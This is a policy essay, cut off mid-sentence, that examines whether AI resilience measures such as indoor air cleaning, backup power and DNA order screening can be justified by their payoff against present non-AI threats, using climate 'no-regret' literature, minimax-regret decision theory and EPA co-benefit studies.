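# Justifying AI resilience measures by their payoff against present non-AI threats

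## The argument that some AI defences are worth having anyway

Some proposed defences against harm from artificial intelligence would be useful even if AI did not exist. The usual example is cleaner indoor air. Respiratory viruses travel in air that other people have breathed out. Ventilation replaces this air with outside air, and filtration removes the particles that carry the virus. Biosecurity researchers want more of both in public buildings because they fear an engineered pandemic, which AI may make easier to start. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, a report on public buildings in the United States, bases its case on catastrophic pandemics and adds germicidal ultraviolet light to the list of equipment. The same equipment would also slow the spread of flu and Covid this winter, since filters catch virus particles whatever their origin.

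People with no particular interest in AI also want equipment that cleans indoor air. The US government is spending $150 million on the technology, an effort that Zimmer (2026) traces to the Covid pandemic. The environmental engineer Linsey Marr showed the press one prototype that might one day protect children in day care. Health Policy Watch's *Indoor Air Pollution* recommends ventilation and filtration for children's health, and lists readiness for outbreaks as a further benefit.

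This overlap is the basis of an argument about which AI defences to pay for. If a defence's benefits against flu, ordinary criminals or power cuts cover its cost, people don't need to agree about AI before buying it. The resulting decision rule is the present-threat test, under which a measure is justified if its payoff against present non-AI threats alone covers its cost.

### What the terms mean

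Developers and governments can try to change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such steps capability-modifying interventions and contrasts them with adaptation, which takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes the rest of society to reduce the harm. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay for general readers, Bernardi compares capability-modifying interventions to cutting carbon emissions and adaptation to building flood defences.

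Part of the argument is that controlling AI models gets harder over time. Bernardi and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that two years later another company advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. As training gets cheaper, more people can build capable systems, and small teams can already strip the safeguards from a model if they have a copy of it. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting under these conditions by repeatedly assessing the risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring whether they worked. Other authors also include the capacity to withstand a shock. This wider sense is more useful for choosing defences, so AI resilience here means society's capacity to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from widely available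 advanced AI.

A hospital's backup generator illustrates the other terms. Bernardi and colleagues list backup power among the remedies for an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Storms and worn-out equipment also cut the power. These are present non-AI threats, meaning sources of harm that exist today and do not depend on AI, such as natural pandemics and ordinary crime. The operations that the generator keeps going during a storm are a co-benefit, which is a gain other than the one the measure was proposed for. The label depends on who proposes the measure. A biosecurity researcher would call avoided flu a co-benefit of clean air, while a children's health campaigner would call pandemic readiness the co-benefit. A novel AI threat is a harm that would not arise, or not at a comparable scale, without advanced AI. One example might be a months-long wave of automated attacks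 on every regional grid at once, against which a generator with two days of fuel would not help much.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument is short.

1. People disagree about how likely AI-enabled harms are and how bad they would be, and whoever chooses the defences cannot wait for that disagreement to end.
2. Some of the proposed defences repay their cost through the harm they prevent from present non-AI threats.
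3. Therefore people can adopt those defences without settling the dispute about AI.

Flu is reason enough to install air filters, even for someone who thinks AI risk is mostly hype. Someone who expects engineered pandemics has a second, stronger reason, so both can support the filters without agreeing about AI risk.

The inference holds only if the measure would do no serious damage in any of the futures people are arguing about, a condition that advocates rarely state. Filters and generators meet it easily, since it is hard to see how they could make AI more dangerous, but other resilience measures may not. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) favour promoting competition among AI developers, including through models that anyone can download. They expect this to help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they concede that it might make a superintelligent system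 harder to control. Someone who fears superintelligence could not accept such a measure for its present benefits alone, however large they were.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a measure prevents enough harm from present threats to cover its cost. This is a factual claim that needs separate evidence for each measure. It is stronger than the claim that a measure helps, since almost any sensible precaution helps with something. Establishing it requires figures, which the people who make the argument have mostly not supplied.

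### Who makes it, and in what form

Steve Newman's essay *AI Could Break Things* (2024) treats worry about AI as a reason to fix old problems. Newman complains that AI policy has become a contest in which each side gains only at the other's expense. He suggests that the two sides could attack respiratory viruses directly, rather than fight over whether to regulate what AI models know about biology. The measures include better ventilation and filtration, vaccines that cover whole families of viruses, wastewater monitoring, and standby factories for tests and vaccines. The essay applies the same idea to phone fraud, which thrives because callers can fake their numbers, and to hacks that work because attackers can trick a mobile carrier into moving an employee's phone number to their own SIM card. Both problems have technical or procedural fixes that institutions have been slow to adopt.

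Newman holds that few AI harms are new in kind, and allows two serious candidates: an end to employment, and loss of control to a superintelligent AI. Newman excludes an engineered pandemic because the likeliest version would involve a virus that spreads much as Covid or flu does. That is a fair description of the virus, but it is less informative about how often such viruses would appear. Under the definition above, an old kind of harm would count as a novel AI threat if it became many times more frequent. Newman also writes little about costs, comparing the trillions of dollars spent on Covid with "relatively cheap measures" without developing the comparison.

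Jeff Kaufman's post *Everyday Clean Air* (2025) applies the reasoning to cleaning indoor air, though it never mentions AI. Kaufman writes as a biosecurity advocate, and the usual advice in that field is to stockpile masks, purifiers and lamps for an emergency. Kaufman objects that stockpiling creates no steady demand, so factories stay small, few people learn to install the products, the designs stay poor and the public first meets them in a crisis. If perhaps a tenth of rooms already had clean air, production capacity, installation skills, designs and public familiarity would all be better when a pandemic came. Kaufman does not believe that the threat of a future pandemic will ever get that many rooms equipped, but fewer sick days and fewer deaths from everyday infections might. The present payoff therefore helps justify the purchase to sceptics, and without it the emergency defence would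 probably never be in place. Kaufman says that the figures an employer or a school would need are missing, and asks for someone to produce them.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of superintelligence, propose resilience as an alternative to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they oppose. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret", meaning that the policies would help however AI develops. One group protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. Another builds the capacity to make policy, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers. The third includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders, such as software makers, in adopting AI.

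Much of this would fail the present-threat test, or at least the reasons given don't show that it would pass. Research on AI risks, for example, doesn't protect anyone from flu. "No regret" has an exact meaning in decision theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it loosely for policies that are robust to being wrong about where AI is going. The present-threat test is stricter, because a measure must be worth having even if AI adds no threat at all.

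On biological weapons their argument runs in the opposite direction. Whatever defends against existing bioterrorism, they write, will also be effective against bioterrorism that uses AI. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, returned to the subject in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers might justify restricting what companies release. They recommended better screening of orders for synthetic biology, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so as to find the gaps. These steps, they said, help whether or not the risk comes from AI. That is plausible for the screening and the tracking, because a terrorist without AI also has to obtain materials. But the present threat in this case is deliberate attack, which is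 rare. Flu comes every year. Screening may still be well worth its price, though "helps regardless" does not show it. (They put the neglect of such measures down to weak government capacity.)

Toner makes a related argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*: society can prepare during the interval between a leading laboratory gaining a dangerous capability and everyone having it, and many of the useful preparations do not involve AI. Toner's reason for making them is still AI, so the argument applies even to a defence with no other use. The term "no regret" has meanwhile spread. In *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND, the American research organisation, lists among its open questions which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today even if a new risk never materialises. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues applied the milder term "low-regret" to a whole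 programme in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The programme followed their reply to AI company employees who wanted governments to pace the development of frontier AI.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit tied to the company OpenAI, is the largest funder in the area and does not rely on this argument. It has committed a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases, and expects to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes in the coming year. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) names four areas for the resilience money: engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. This is a broader use of "resilience" than that of Bernardi and colleagues, which would exclude model safety. In biology, the Foundation gives priority to "pathogen-agnostic" defences, such as indoor air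 cleaning, that do not require knowing in advance which organism is coming. Its stated reason is that bad actors could use AI to create many different threats, and it does not cite natural disease as a reason.

But a defence that works against an unknown engineered organism will often work against a natural one. For example, the Foundation is giving SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, $17.2 million to speed up a detection system that sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The project aims to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three. Conventional detection searches for pathogens on a list, and SecureBio worries that an attacker could engineer one that matches nothing on it. A new natural virus would also be missing from the list, so the system has a present payoff, although nobody chose it for that. The example also counts against the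 confident claim that existing defences carry over, because list-based detection is an existing defence that an attacker could design a pathogen to evade.

### What opponents have actually agreed on

If some defences are worth having whichever side of the dispute about AI is right, we might expect people on opposite sides to endorse them together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, offers a partial test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon reaches superintelligence. The article describes many actions as sensible in any possible future.

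Nearly all the actions they went on to name concern AI itself. They want more research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, no autonomous AI control over critical systems, transparency from developers, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They want governments to watch for any explosive, secret acceleration of AI research and to have the expertise to follow the industry. They also welcome the spread of AI through the economy. Hardening society comes up only in passing, with no mention of air filters, vaccines or hospital generators. They say governments may have to coordinate when people outside the AI companies must put defences in place, and that defenders may learn to use AI against cyberattacks.

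This is decent evidence that people with opposed forecasts can agree on policy, but it does little to support the present-threat argument, because the value of the measures they agreed on depends almost entirely on AI mattering a good deal, which both camps already believed. It doesn't count heavily against the argument either, since the statement grew out of a workshop where participants were looking for disagreements about AI's near future, not discussing public health. Still, it shows that co-benefits are not the only route to consensus. The present-threat argument is needed more for groups that have no view on AI and a budget to balance, such as a school board or a hospital trust.

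### Two questions for anyone using the test

The test of usefulness against present non-AI threats gives a sufficient reason to buy a measure, but a measure that fails it may still be worth having. To guard against loss of control to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human involvement in high-stakes decisions and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles. These measures are nearly useless against flu, theft or storms, so they fail the test however serious the danger from AI is. Deciding whether to fund them therefore reopens the argument over speculative risks that the test was meant to avoid.

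The board would also need to know how much the verdict depends on which benefits are counted. Kaufman imagines a school superintendent whose district loses $50 for each day a pupil is absent, and who wants to know how soon an air-cleaning system would pay for itself. That calculation includes only the district's lost funding. A health ministry would also count parents' lost wages, grandparents infected at home, and some allowance for the next natural pandemic, so it could easily find the system worthwhile when the superintendent would not.

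## Writing the test as a calculation

The superintendent in Kaufman's example can decide about air cleaning without forming a view on AI. City planners have long wanted to make this kind of decision about climate change. A dam or a drainage network lasts for decades, and the climate models an engineer might use to choose its size often disagree. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Ghana, where one model projects 20% more rain by the end of the century and another projects 30% less. An engineer who relied on either projection could build a dam or drainage network of the wrong size.

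The economist Stéphane Hallegatte had already proposed five ways around this problem in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009). One is to select "no-regret" strategies, which "yield benefits even in absence of climate change". Repairing leaky water pipes is a standard example, since it saves water in any climate. Hallegatte and colleagues add sea walls, which in many coastal cities would be worth building against storm surges at today's sea level. The other approaches mostly limit the losses from a wrong forecast, for example by keeping decisions reversible or by adding a safety margin while it is still cheap.

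Under Hallegatte's wording, a measure can qualify by yielding some benefit without climate change, even if it costs more than it returns. NAB, Vanuatu's advisory board on climate change, has a stricter definition for no-regrets ways of cutting emissions. Their benefits must equal or exceed their cost to society, "excluding the benefits of climate change mitigation". Replacing climate change with AI in this definition gives the present-threat test.

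If such measures pay for themselves, we might expect someone to have bought them already. Hallegatte's *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* raised this puzzle about flood protection in Mumbai and gave possible reasons, including imperfect capital markets, fragmented institutions and the weak political position of the people who live in the flood zone. If an AI resilience measure is estimated to pay for itself but has no buyers, we need to find a similar explanation or recheck the estimate.

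### Two meanings of "no-regret"

The idea became popular in climate adaptation, and few people questioned it. Preston, Mustelin and Maloney, in *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide* (2015), searched Google Scholar for documents published between 2003 and 2012 and found 108 that used the language of no-regrets, low-regrets or "win win" options. Of these, 71 endorsed the idea, 3 criticised it, and the rest took no clear position or were irrelevant.

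The search probably made the result more lopsided. According to the paper's appendix, 76 of the 108 documents came from search phrases containing "pursue", "implement", "select", "choose", "should be" or "must be", which people use to recommend things. Searches for "win win", a looser idea, produced 40. So the count is better evidence that people recommended these measures without much argument than that the field had examined and approved the idea.

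Preston and colleagues also noticed that people use "no-regret" in different senses. In what we can call the co-benefit sense, a no-regret action addresses a current hazard and brings other benefits. In the every-future sense, which they think is perhaps more common, it brings net benefits under all future climate change scenarios. They complain that authors are vague about whose regret they mean.

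In climate policy the difference rarely matters. A repaired pipe, for example, saves money now and will keep saving it whether the future is wet or dry. Some definitions require both. A Caribbean briefing from the climate and development network CDKN (2017) says that no-regrets options provide benefits without climate change and also across a wide range of uncertain futures.

With AI the two senses come apart. Transparency rules, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting, all on Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" list, might well help in many AI futures. An employee who can safely report a hidden defect is useful if AI develops slowly, and perhaps more useful if it develops fast. But such rules do little about natural pandemics, burglary or storms. (A whistleblower law that covered every industry would also expose ordinary fraud, so some of this depends on the drafting.)

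The futures under discussion differ in how fast AI advances and how dangerous it becomes, but they all contain a lot of AI. So a policy can do well in all of them and still have almost no value against present non-AI threats.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) also relies on the every-future sense. It recommends robust decision making, a method in which analysts test a strategy in hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. If all of those futures include a serious AI incident, a crisis hotline between AI companies could score very well despite having no value against flu. To turn this method into the present-threat test, the analysts would have to add a future in which AI poses no new threat and require the measure to cover its cost there.

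### Four quantities

The test and its alternatives need only four quantities:

- **C** is the full cost of the measure over its lifetime.
- **N** is the present payoff, meaning the harm that the measure prevents from present non-AI threats.
- **A** is the extra payoff, on top of N, if the AI threat arrives.
- **p** is the probability that it arrives during the measure's lifetime.

C, N and A have to be in the same unit, such as dollars, and cover the same period. N depends on whose losses count and which threats are included. N is also an average, so an air filter can pass the test and then prevent very little over ten mild winters.

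The present-threat test is then

N ≥ C.

Neither A nor p appears in it, which is why people who disagree about AI can use it together. Someone who is willing to estimate all four quantities can go further. If the AI threat arrives, the measure is worth N + A − C. If it doesn't, the measure is worth N − C. Weighting these two results by their probabilities gives the expected net value:

p(N + A − C) + (1 − p)(N − C) = N + pA − C.

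Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the threshold probability, above which the measure is worth its cost:

threshold = (C − N) / A.

If a measure passes the test, C − N is zero or negative, so no minimum probability is needed. The threshold for a measure that fails is how likely the AI threat would have to be to justify the purchase. If the shortfall C − N is larger than A, the threshold is above 100%, and the purchase would not be justified even if the AI threat were certain.

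Hallegatte and colleagues give figures that fit this scheme for protecting New Orleans against Category 5 hurricanes, the strongest class, at a cost of about $20 billion. Using a current 1-in-500 chance of such a hurricane each year and discounting future benefits at 3% a year, they value the protection at $6 billion. If climate change and sinking land made such flooding five times as likely over the century, the value would rise to $23 billion. In billions of dollars, then, C is 20, N is 6 and A is 17. The project fails a test based on present hurricanes, and its threshold is 14/17, or about 82%.

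That threshold is sensitive to the other inputs. Hallegatte and colleagues argue that a large flood would do at least twice the damage insurers estimate. Doubling the damage raises N to 12 and the total to 46, and the threshold falls to about 24%, but the project still fails the test. With a discount rate of 7% and the original damage estimate, N is only 1.3 and A is 1.1, so even in full, A could not cover the shortfall of 18.7. After allowing for further disagreements, such as how much weight to give to losses among the poor, Hallegatte and colleagues get benefits from $0.6 billion to $140 billion. They conclude that in cases like this a cost-benefit analysis is more useful for organising a debate than for settling it.

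The economist Charles Manski observes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that conclusions drawn from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions invite sharp disputes. This gives some support to the present-threat test, which leaves out the most disputed inputs. But weak assumptions also support weaker conclusions. Knowing N and C is enough to show that a measure beats doing nothing, though not that it is the best use of the money.

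### What a pass establishes

If N is at least C and the measure does no harm when the AI threat arrives (A is not negative), the funder at least breaks even without the threat and does no worse with it. Buying the measure is then at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the value of p.

Without the condition about harm, this reasoning fails. Suppose a measure costs 100 and has a present payoff of 120, but would make an AI-enabled disaster worse by 200. It passes the test by 20, but its expected net value is 20 − 200p, which is negative once p exceeds 10%. Sea walls raise the same problem in climate planning. A wall built now can encourage people to build homes behind it, which increases the damage from a later flood. Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* says that such a wall may not be a no-regret measure. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation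 actions*, written for the Scottish Government, adds that a no-regret action must not involve hard trade-offs with other policy goals.

A measure can also be worth buying without passing the test, because a large enough pA can make up the difference when N falls short of C. The test does not rank measures, because it compares each one only with doing nothing. Preston and colleagues make a similar complaint about no-regrets measures in climate policy, which they say rest on the assumption that any opportunity costs are acceptable. An opportunity cost is the value of whatever the same money could have bought instead.

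Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend and can pay for only one of two measures. Measure X might be a programme to clean the air in offices and schools. Measure Y might be a set of emergency controls that could cut rogue AI systems off from banks and power grids but would be of little use in an ordinary outage.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Present payoff (N) | Extra payoff if the AI threat arrives (A) | Passes the test? | Threshold probability |
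|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 120 | 200 | Yes | None |
| Y | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | No | 1.8% |

If p is the probability that the AI threat arrives, X has an expected net value of 20 + 200p and Y has one of −90 + 5,000p. The two are equal when p is about 2.3%. At 1%, X is worth 22 and Y loses 40. At 2%, Y is worth buying on its own, with a value of 10, but X is still better at 24. At 5%, X is worth 30 and Y is worth 160.

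So a funder who thinks the probability is 5% and applies only the present-threat test will buy X and give up an expected 130. X passes the test correctly, since it is worth its price. But 5% is hardly extreme among people who worry about AI, and the test would have excluded the measure they prefer before anyone compared it with X.

### Regret, with and without probabilities

Someone who doubts that anyone can estimate p might hope to avoid this result by not using probabilities. Decision theorists have rules for choosing without them, and the best known uses regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded, given how things turned out.

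If no AI threat arrives, the best choice is X, which gains 20. Y loses 90, so the regret from choosing Y is 110. If the threat arrives, the best choice is Y, which gains 4,910. X gains 220, so the regret from choosing X is 4,690. The table adds the option of buying nothing.

| Choice | Net value without the AI threat | Net value with it | Regret without the AI threat | Regret with it | Largest regret |
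|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund X | 20 | 220 | 0 | 4,690 | 4,690 |
| Fund Y | −90 | 4,910 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Fund neither | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4,910 | 4,910 |

The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is Y, which fails the present-threat test. X passes the test, but its largest regret is only slightly smaller than that of buying nothing.

"No-regret" is therefore a misleading name for measures that pass. The test protects a funder from regretting a defence they bought if the AI threat never comes, but not from regretting one they didn't buy if it does. For Y, considered by itself, the first mistake costs 90 and the second costs 4,910. A budget holder may still regret losing the 90 more, because auditors can see wasted money, while the loss from a missing defence is not visible until after a disaster.

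"Low-regret" can mislead in the opposite direction. Coastal Wiki uses it for measures whose costs are relatively low compared with the potentially large benefits if the projected changes occur. Y fits that description well, since it costs 100 and could return 5,010. But Y would lose nine-tenths of its cost if the AI threat never arrived, so it isn't low-regret in the stricter sense of being nearly worth its cost whatever happens. Anyone judging a proposal labelled "low-regret" should ask for N as a separate figure.

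Minimax regret is an established rule. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, trace it to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and list uses in flood defence, waste management and facility siting. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy by scoring 100 candidate policies in each of 100 possible states of the world. Allowing for uncertainty in this way favoured faster emissions cuts.

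Anderson and Zachary explain why planners like the rule. It needs no probabilities, which helps a public body show that it has no favourites. It also ignores costs that are the same whatever the planner does. Nobody knows the total damage that an AI-enabled attack would cause, but damage that occurs under both X and Y cancels out when we subtract one from the other. By contrast, a rule that minimised the worst total cost could let a single disaster scenario decide everything, even if the available choices barely affected the outcome of that disaster.

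Still, the rule's choice of Y is not decisive. Anderson and Zachary warn that the rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. For example, X and Y each have zero regret in one of the two futures, so at even odds the expected regret of each is exactly half its largest regret. Choosing the measure with the smaller largest regret therefore gives the same answer as assuming that the AI threat has a 50% chance of arriving. A funder who puts the chance at one in a thousand would expect to gain about 20 from X and lose 85 on Y, but the rule would still select Y.

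The rule also allows an advocate to change the recommendation by assuming a larger disaster, without offering any evidence that the threat is likely. With the other figures fixed, Y has the smaller maximum regret once its extra payoff exceeds 420, so raising the estimate from 400 to 5,000 would change the recommendation to Y.

A more technical objection is that an option nobody chooses can affect the result. Suppose someone submits a third proposal, which would gain 4,650 if no AI threat arrives and lose 1,000 if one does. The best result without the threat is now 4,650, so Y's largest regret rises from 110 to 4,740. X's stays at 4,690, and the third proposal's is 5,910. The rule now ranks X above Y, although nothing about either has changed. The third proposal has to be extreme to reverse the ranking here because the gap between X and Y is wide. In closer contests a more modest proposal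 could reverse it, and Anderson and Zachary point out that firms competing for public projects could exploit this.

Manski answers this objection in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He argues that breaking the principle is not in itself a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret, and that what matters is how doing so affects people's welfare. That seems a fair defence of the rule in general. For a funder choosing between X and Y, the rule's dependence on A is a more serious problem, because A is the estimate with the least evidence behind it and the rule ignores how improbable it is. The 1.8% threshold and the 2.3% crossover also depend on A, but the funder can at least see from them what would have to be true about the AI threat for Y to be the better purchase.

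## Deciding which threats to count

There is usually more evidence for the present payoff N than for A, the extra payoff if an AI threat arrives, because losses from threats such as flu and burglary are already recorded. Analysts still have to decide which of these losses to count, and two honest analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same measure because they count different ones.

Anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis has to decide which hazards to include, whose losses to count, and over how many years. This test also requires a harder decision about how to treat crimes in which the offender used AI.

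### Hazards, losses and years

A dangerous virus can spread from an animal, escape from a laboratory or be released by terrorists. All three can happen without AI, so they all count as present non-AI threats. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Health agencies count flu cases every winter, but biological attacks are so rare that any estimate of the yearly loss relies heavily on judgement. An advocate who reports a single N hides this difference. Reporting a figure for each hazard is better, because a reader who distrusts the terrorism estimate can subtract it and see whether the measure still passes.

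An air filter also removes wildfire smoke, which a biosecurity researcher may not have had in mind. Smoke still belongs in N because it exists today and does not depend on AI, and the test does not require a benefit to resemble the AI threat.

The choice of whose losses to count can raise or lower N. If better security at one hospital sends criminals to the hospital across town, the first hospital's N may be large while the country's is close to zero. If an organisation protects mostly other people, its own N may be small while the country's is large. N also depends on whether benefits abroad are counted. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* describes a power-plant rule from the first Trump administration, for which the agency's main estimates left out the global benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. A health ministry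 makes the same choice if it ignores the foreign lives it saves by stopping an outbreak early.

No single boundary suits every purpose, but C and N need to use the same one. If an analyst compares one firm's costs with the world's benefits, a measure that passes is worth having for the world, but the firm may not buy it.

The choice of years also affects the estimate. Suppose a disaster causes 1,000 in damage about once every fifty years, an average of 20 a year. An analyst with only ten years of records will probably find either no disasters and estimate the annual loss at zero, or one disaster and estimate it at 100. Records of respiratory disease that begin in 2020 have this problem because Covid dominates them. Estimating losses from rare events requires a long record or an openly stated probability. The period also has to cover the measure's whole life, including the expensive first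 year.

### Crimes in which the offender used AI

Suppose a fraudster who used to write every letter personally now has a chatbot draft them. Time often limits how much crime someone can commit, so a fraudster who can write a letter in a fifth of the time may send five times as many. This may therefore be more than an ordinary crime, even though fraud is far older than AI and the chatbot only saves time.

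A hypothetical country had 1,000 frauds a year before chatbots. It now has 1,800, and the offender used AI in 1,500 of them. Under the strict form of the test, an analyst should count only the frauds that would happen if AI did not exist. Counting all 1,800 is too high if AI added any frauds. Excluding every case involving AI leaves 300, which is far too low because many of the 1,500 offenders would have committed fraud anyway. The old figure of 1,000 is a reasonable guess only if nothing else has changed, and banks, payment apps and policing probably have.

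Counting AI-assisted crime makes the test easier to pass, but the result then depends partly on AI, which the test was supposed to leave out. Excluding such crime requires a baseline without AI, which nobody can observe directly any more.

There is a reasonable case for counting AI-enabled fraud that has already happened. People use the test so that they can act without settling a dispute about the future, and a sceptic who expects no AI catastrophe can still accept police records of past fraud. But if a measure passes with this fraud counted, that does not establish that it would be worth having if AI added no threat at all.

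A funder can ask for both figures. The strict N uses an estimated baseline without AI, while the current N includes every loss at today's level, whether or not the offender used AI. If a measure passes on the strict figure, its supporters don't have to agree about AI. If it passes only on the current figure, they have to agree about what AI is doing now, which is much easier than agreeing about what it will do in ten years.

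Estimating the strict figure means using indirect evidence, such as data from the years before chatbots became common, or on crimes for which AI is of little use. These methods will give a range, and they require deciding which tools count as AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that anyone could download them. Language models build on those tools. Since a novel AI threat is one that depends on *advanced* AI, a sensible baseline would include the older tools and exclude only what recent models have added.

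### An example: screening DNA orders

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Screening means checking the order and the customer's identity before shipping. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that better screening helps with or without AI, but that doesn't settle whether it passes the present-threat test.

Suppose that a screening programme costs 100 over its lifetime. The payoffs below are invented, and each row includes the one above it.

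| Threats that count | Present payoff (N) | N − C | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreaks | 0 | −100 | No |
| Also deliberate misuse without AI | 60 | −40 | No |
| Also misuse in which AI gave routine help | 130 | 30 | Yes |

Natural outbreaks add nothing to the payoff, because they start without anyone ordering DNA. Deliberate misuse without AI brings it to 60, though in practice this figure would be unreliable because it averages many quiet years with a very rare disaster. The last 70 comes from cases in which AI gave only routine help, such as drafting correspondence. The programme passes if those cases count, but otherwise fails.

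The funder can narrow the disagreement without knowing the exact baseline. Let f be the share of the last 70 that would have occurred without AI. The strict payoff is then 60 + 70f, which reaches 100 when f is 4/7, or about 57%. The funder therefore needs to judge only whether more than 57% of that harm would have happened anyway. People may still disagree about that, but it is a more manageable question than what counts as an AI threat.

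The label does not change the programme's value. In the formula N + pA − C, a harm that is already occurring has a probability of 1, so the 70 counts in full whether the analyst puts it in N or in A. Either way, the programme is worth 30 before counting future threats. The label only affects whether supporters can say the programme passes without counting AI threats.

### Evidence from American air pollution rules

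Labels of this kind have a long history in US environmental policy. In *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020) studied the 58 major rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2019. A rule is major if its economic impact reaches $100 million in at least one year. EPA had put a money value on at least some of the benefits for 48 of the 58 rules.

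For each rule, they identified the pollutant the agency was trying to reduce. They called the benefits of reducing it targeted benefits and all other benefits co-benefits. They took the costs and benefits from EPA's own analyses, usually for a single future year with the rule in full operation, and used the midpoint where EPA gave a range. The figures are therefore forecasts, and some may leave out initial spending on equipment.

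Aldy and colleagues admit that sorting benefits into targeted benefits and co-benefits took judgement. In 1998, for example, EPA limited nitrogen oxides because they form ozone, which was drifting across state lines. Aldy and colleagues treated ozone as the target, so they counted the gains from fewer fine particles and cleaner water as co-benefits. If they had treated nitrogen oxides as the target, they would have sorted the benefits differently. They also counted fuel savings as a targeted benefit of three vehicle rules. From EPA's standpoint alone, those savings could be a co-benefit, which would move about $130 billion out of the targeted category.

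Co-benefits made up about 46% of the benefits on average, though the share ranged from 0% to 100%. Of these co-benefits, 96% came from reducing fine particles (PM2.5), which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and contribute to early deaths. All 16 rules aimed at fine particles had targeted benefits greater than their costs, but 79% of the rules aimed at hazardous pollutants such as mercury did not.

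The best-known finding is that co-benefits decided whether a rule had positive net benefits in about half of cases. The wording differs between versions of the paper. An early draft, quoted in R Street Institute's *Increasing Consistency and Transparency in Considering Benefits and Costs*, covered rules up to 2016 and gave the share as "the majority of cases". The 2020 working paper has "exactly half", and the published version, *Cobenefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2021), has "nearly half".

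Even "nearly half" may be too high. In the working paper, targeted benefits fell short of costs for half of the 48 rules, or 24. Five rules had negative net benefits even with co-benefits included. Unless harmful side effects caused any of those five losses, co-benefits turned a loss into a gain for 19 rules, or about 40%, so the verdict on many rules still depends on how their benefits are labeled.

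It is also hard to tell how much of this reflects the rules themselves and how much reflects the way their benefits were counted. Aldy and colleagues note that co-benefits may really be large, or may just be easier to value. Researchers have well-established methods for valuing the health effects of fine particles but only recently developed equivalent ones for mercury. Analysts also have little reason to value the remaining benefits once they have shown that benefits exceed costs. The same could happen with AI resilience. If flu has the best data, it will probably dominate the N of any measure that affects flu.

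### Is a co-benefit just a benefit?

Aldy and colleagues argue that "co-benefit" is only a semantic category. A person who avoids a heart attack because the air has less soot is equally well off whichever pollutant the regulation named. The national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which Congress set in 1974 to save fuel, also reduced road deaths. An amendment can also turn a co-benefit into a targeted benefit. The original aim of the fuel economy standards was to cut fuel use after the 1973–74 oil shock, and cutting greenhouse gases was a co-benefit until Congress added it as an aim in 2007.

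The argument also applies to harmful side effects. EPA expected a 2010 rule for cement plants to increase carbon dioxide emissions, because the pollution controls used electricity, and it counted those emissions as a cost. Anyone who counts avoided flu as a benefit of an AI resilience proposal should also count the electricity its air cleaners use.

In the air pollution dispute, critics wanted to count only the benefit for which EPA proposed the rule. The present-threat test does the reverse, leaving out the AI benefit and counting only the others. Aldy and colleagues provide some support for this, since they observe that an analyst who shows that a subset of the benefits exceeds the costs has shown enough, even if the subset consists entirely of co-benefits. (This assumes that the benefits left out are not negative.)

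Critics reasonably object that if the co-benefits are so large, they should be pursued directly. Susan Dudley, a specialist in regulation, made this point in 2012 about a rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Most of the rule's measured benefits came from reducing fine particles, and Dudley argued that a rule aimed at those particles would reduce them more cheaply.

Aldy and colleagues answer with a simple model. There are two pollutants and two ways of cutting pollution, and each method works mainly on one pollutant but also reduces the other. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each method, the reductions in the two pollutants are

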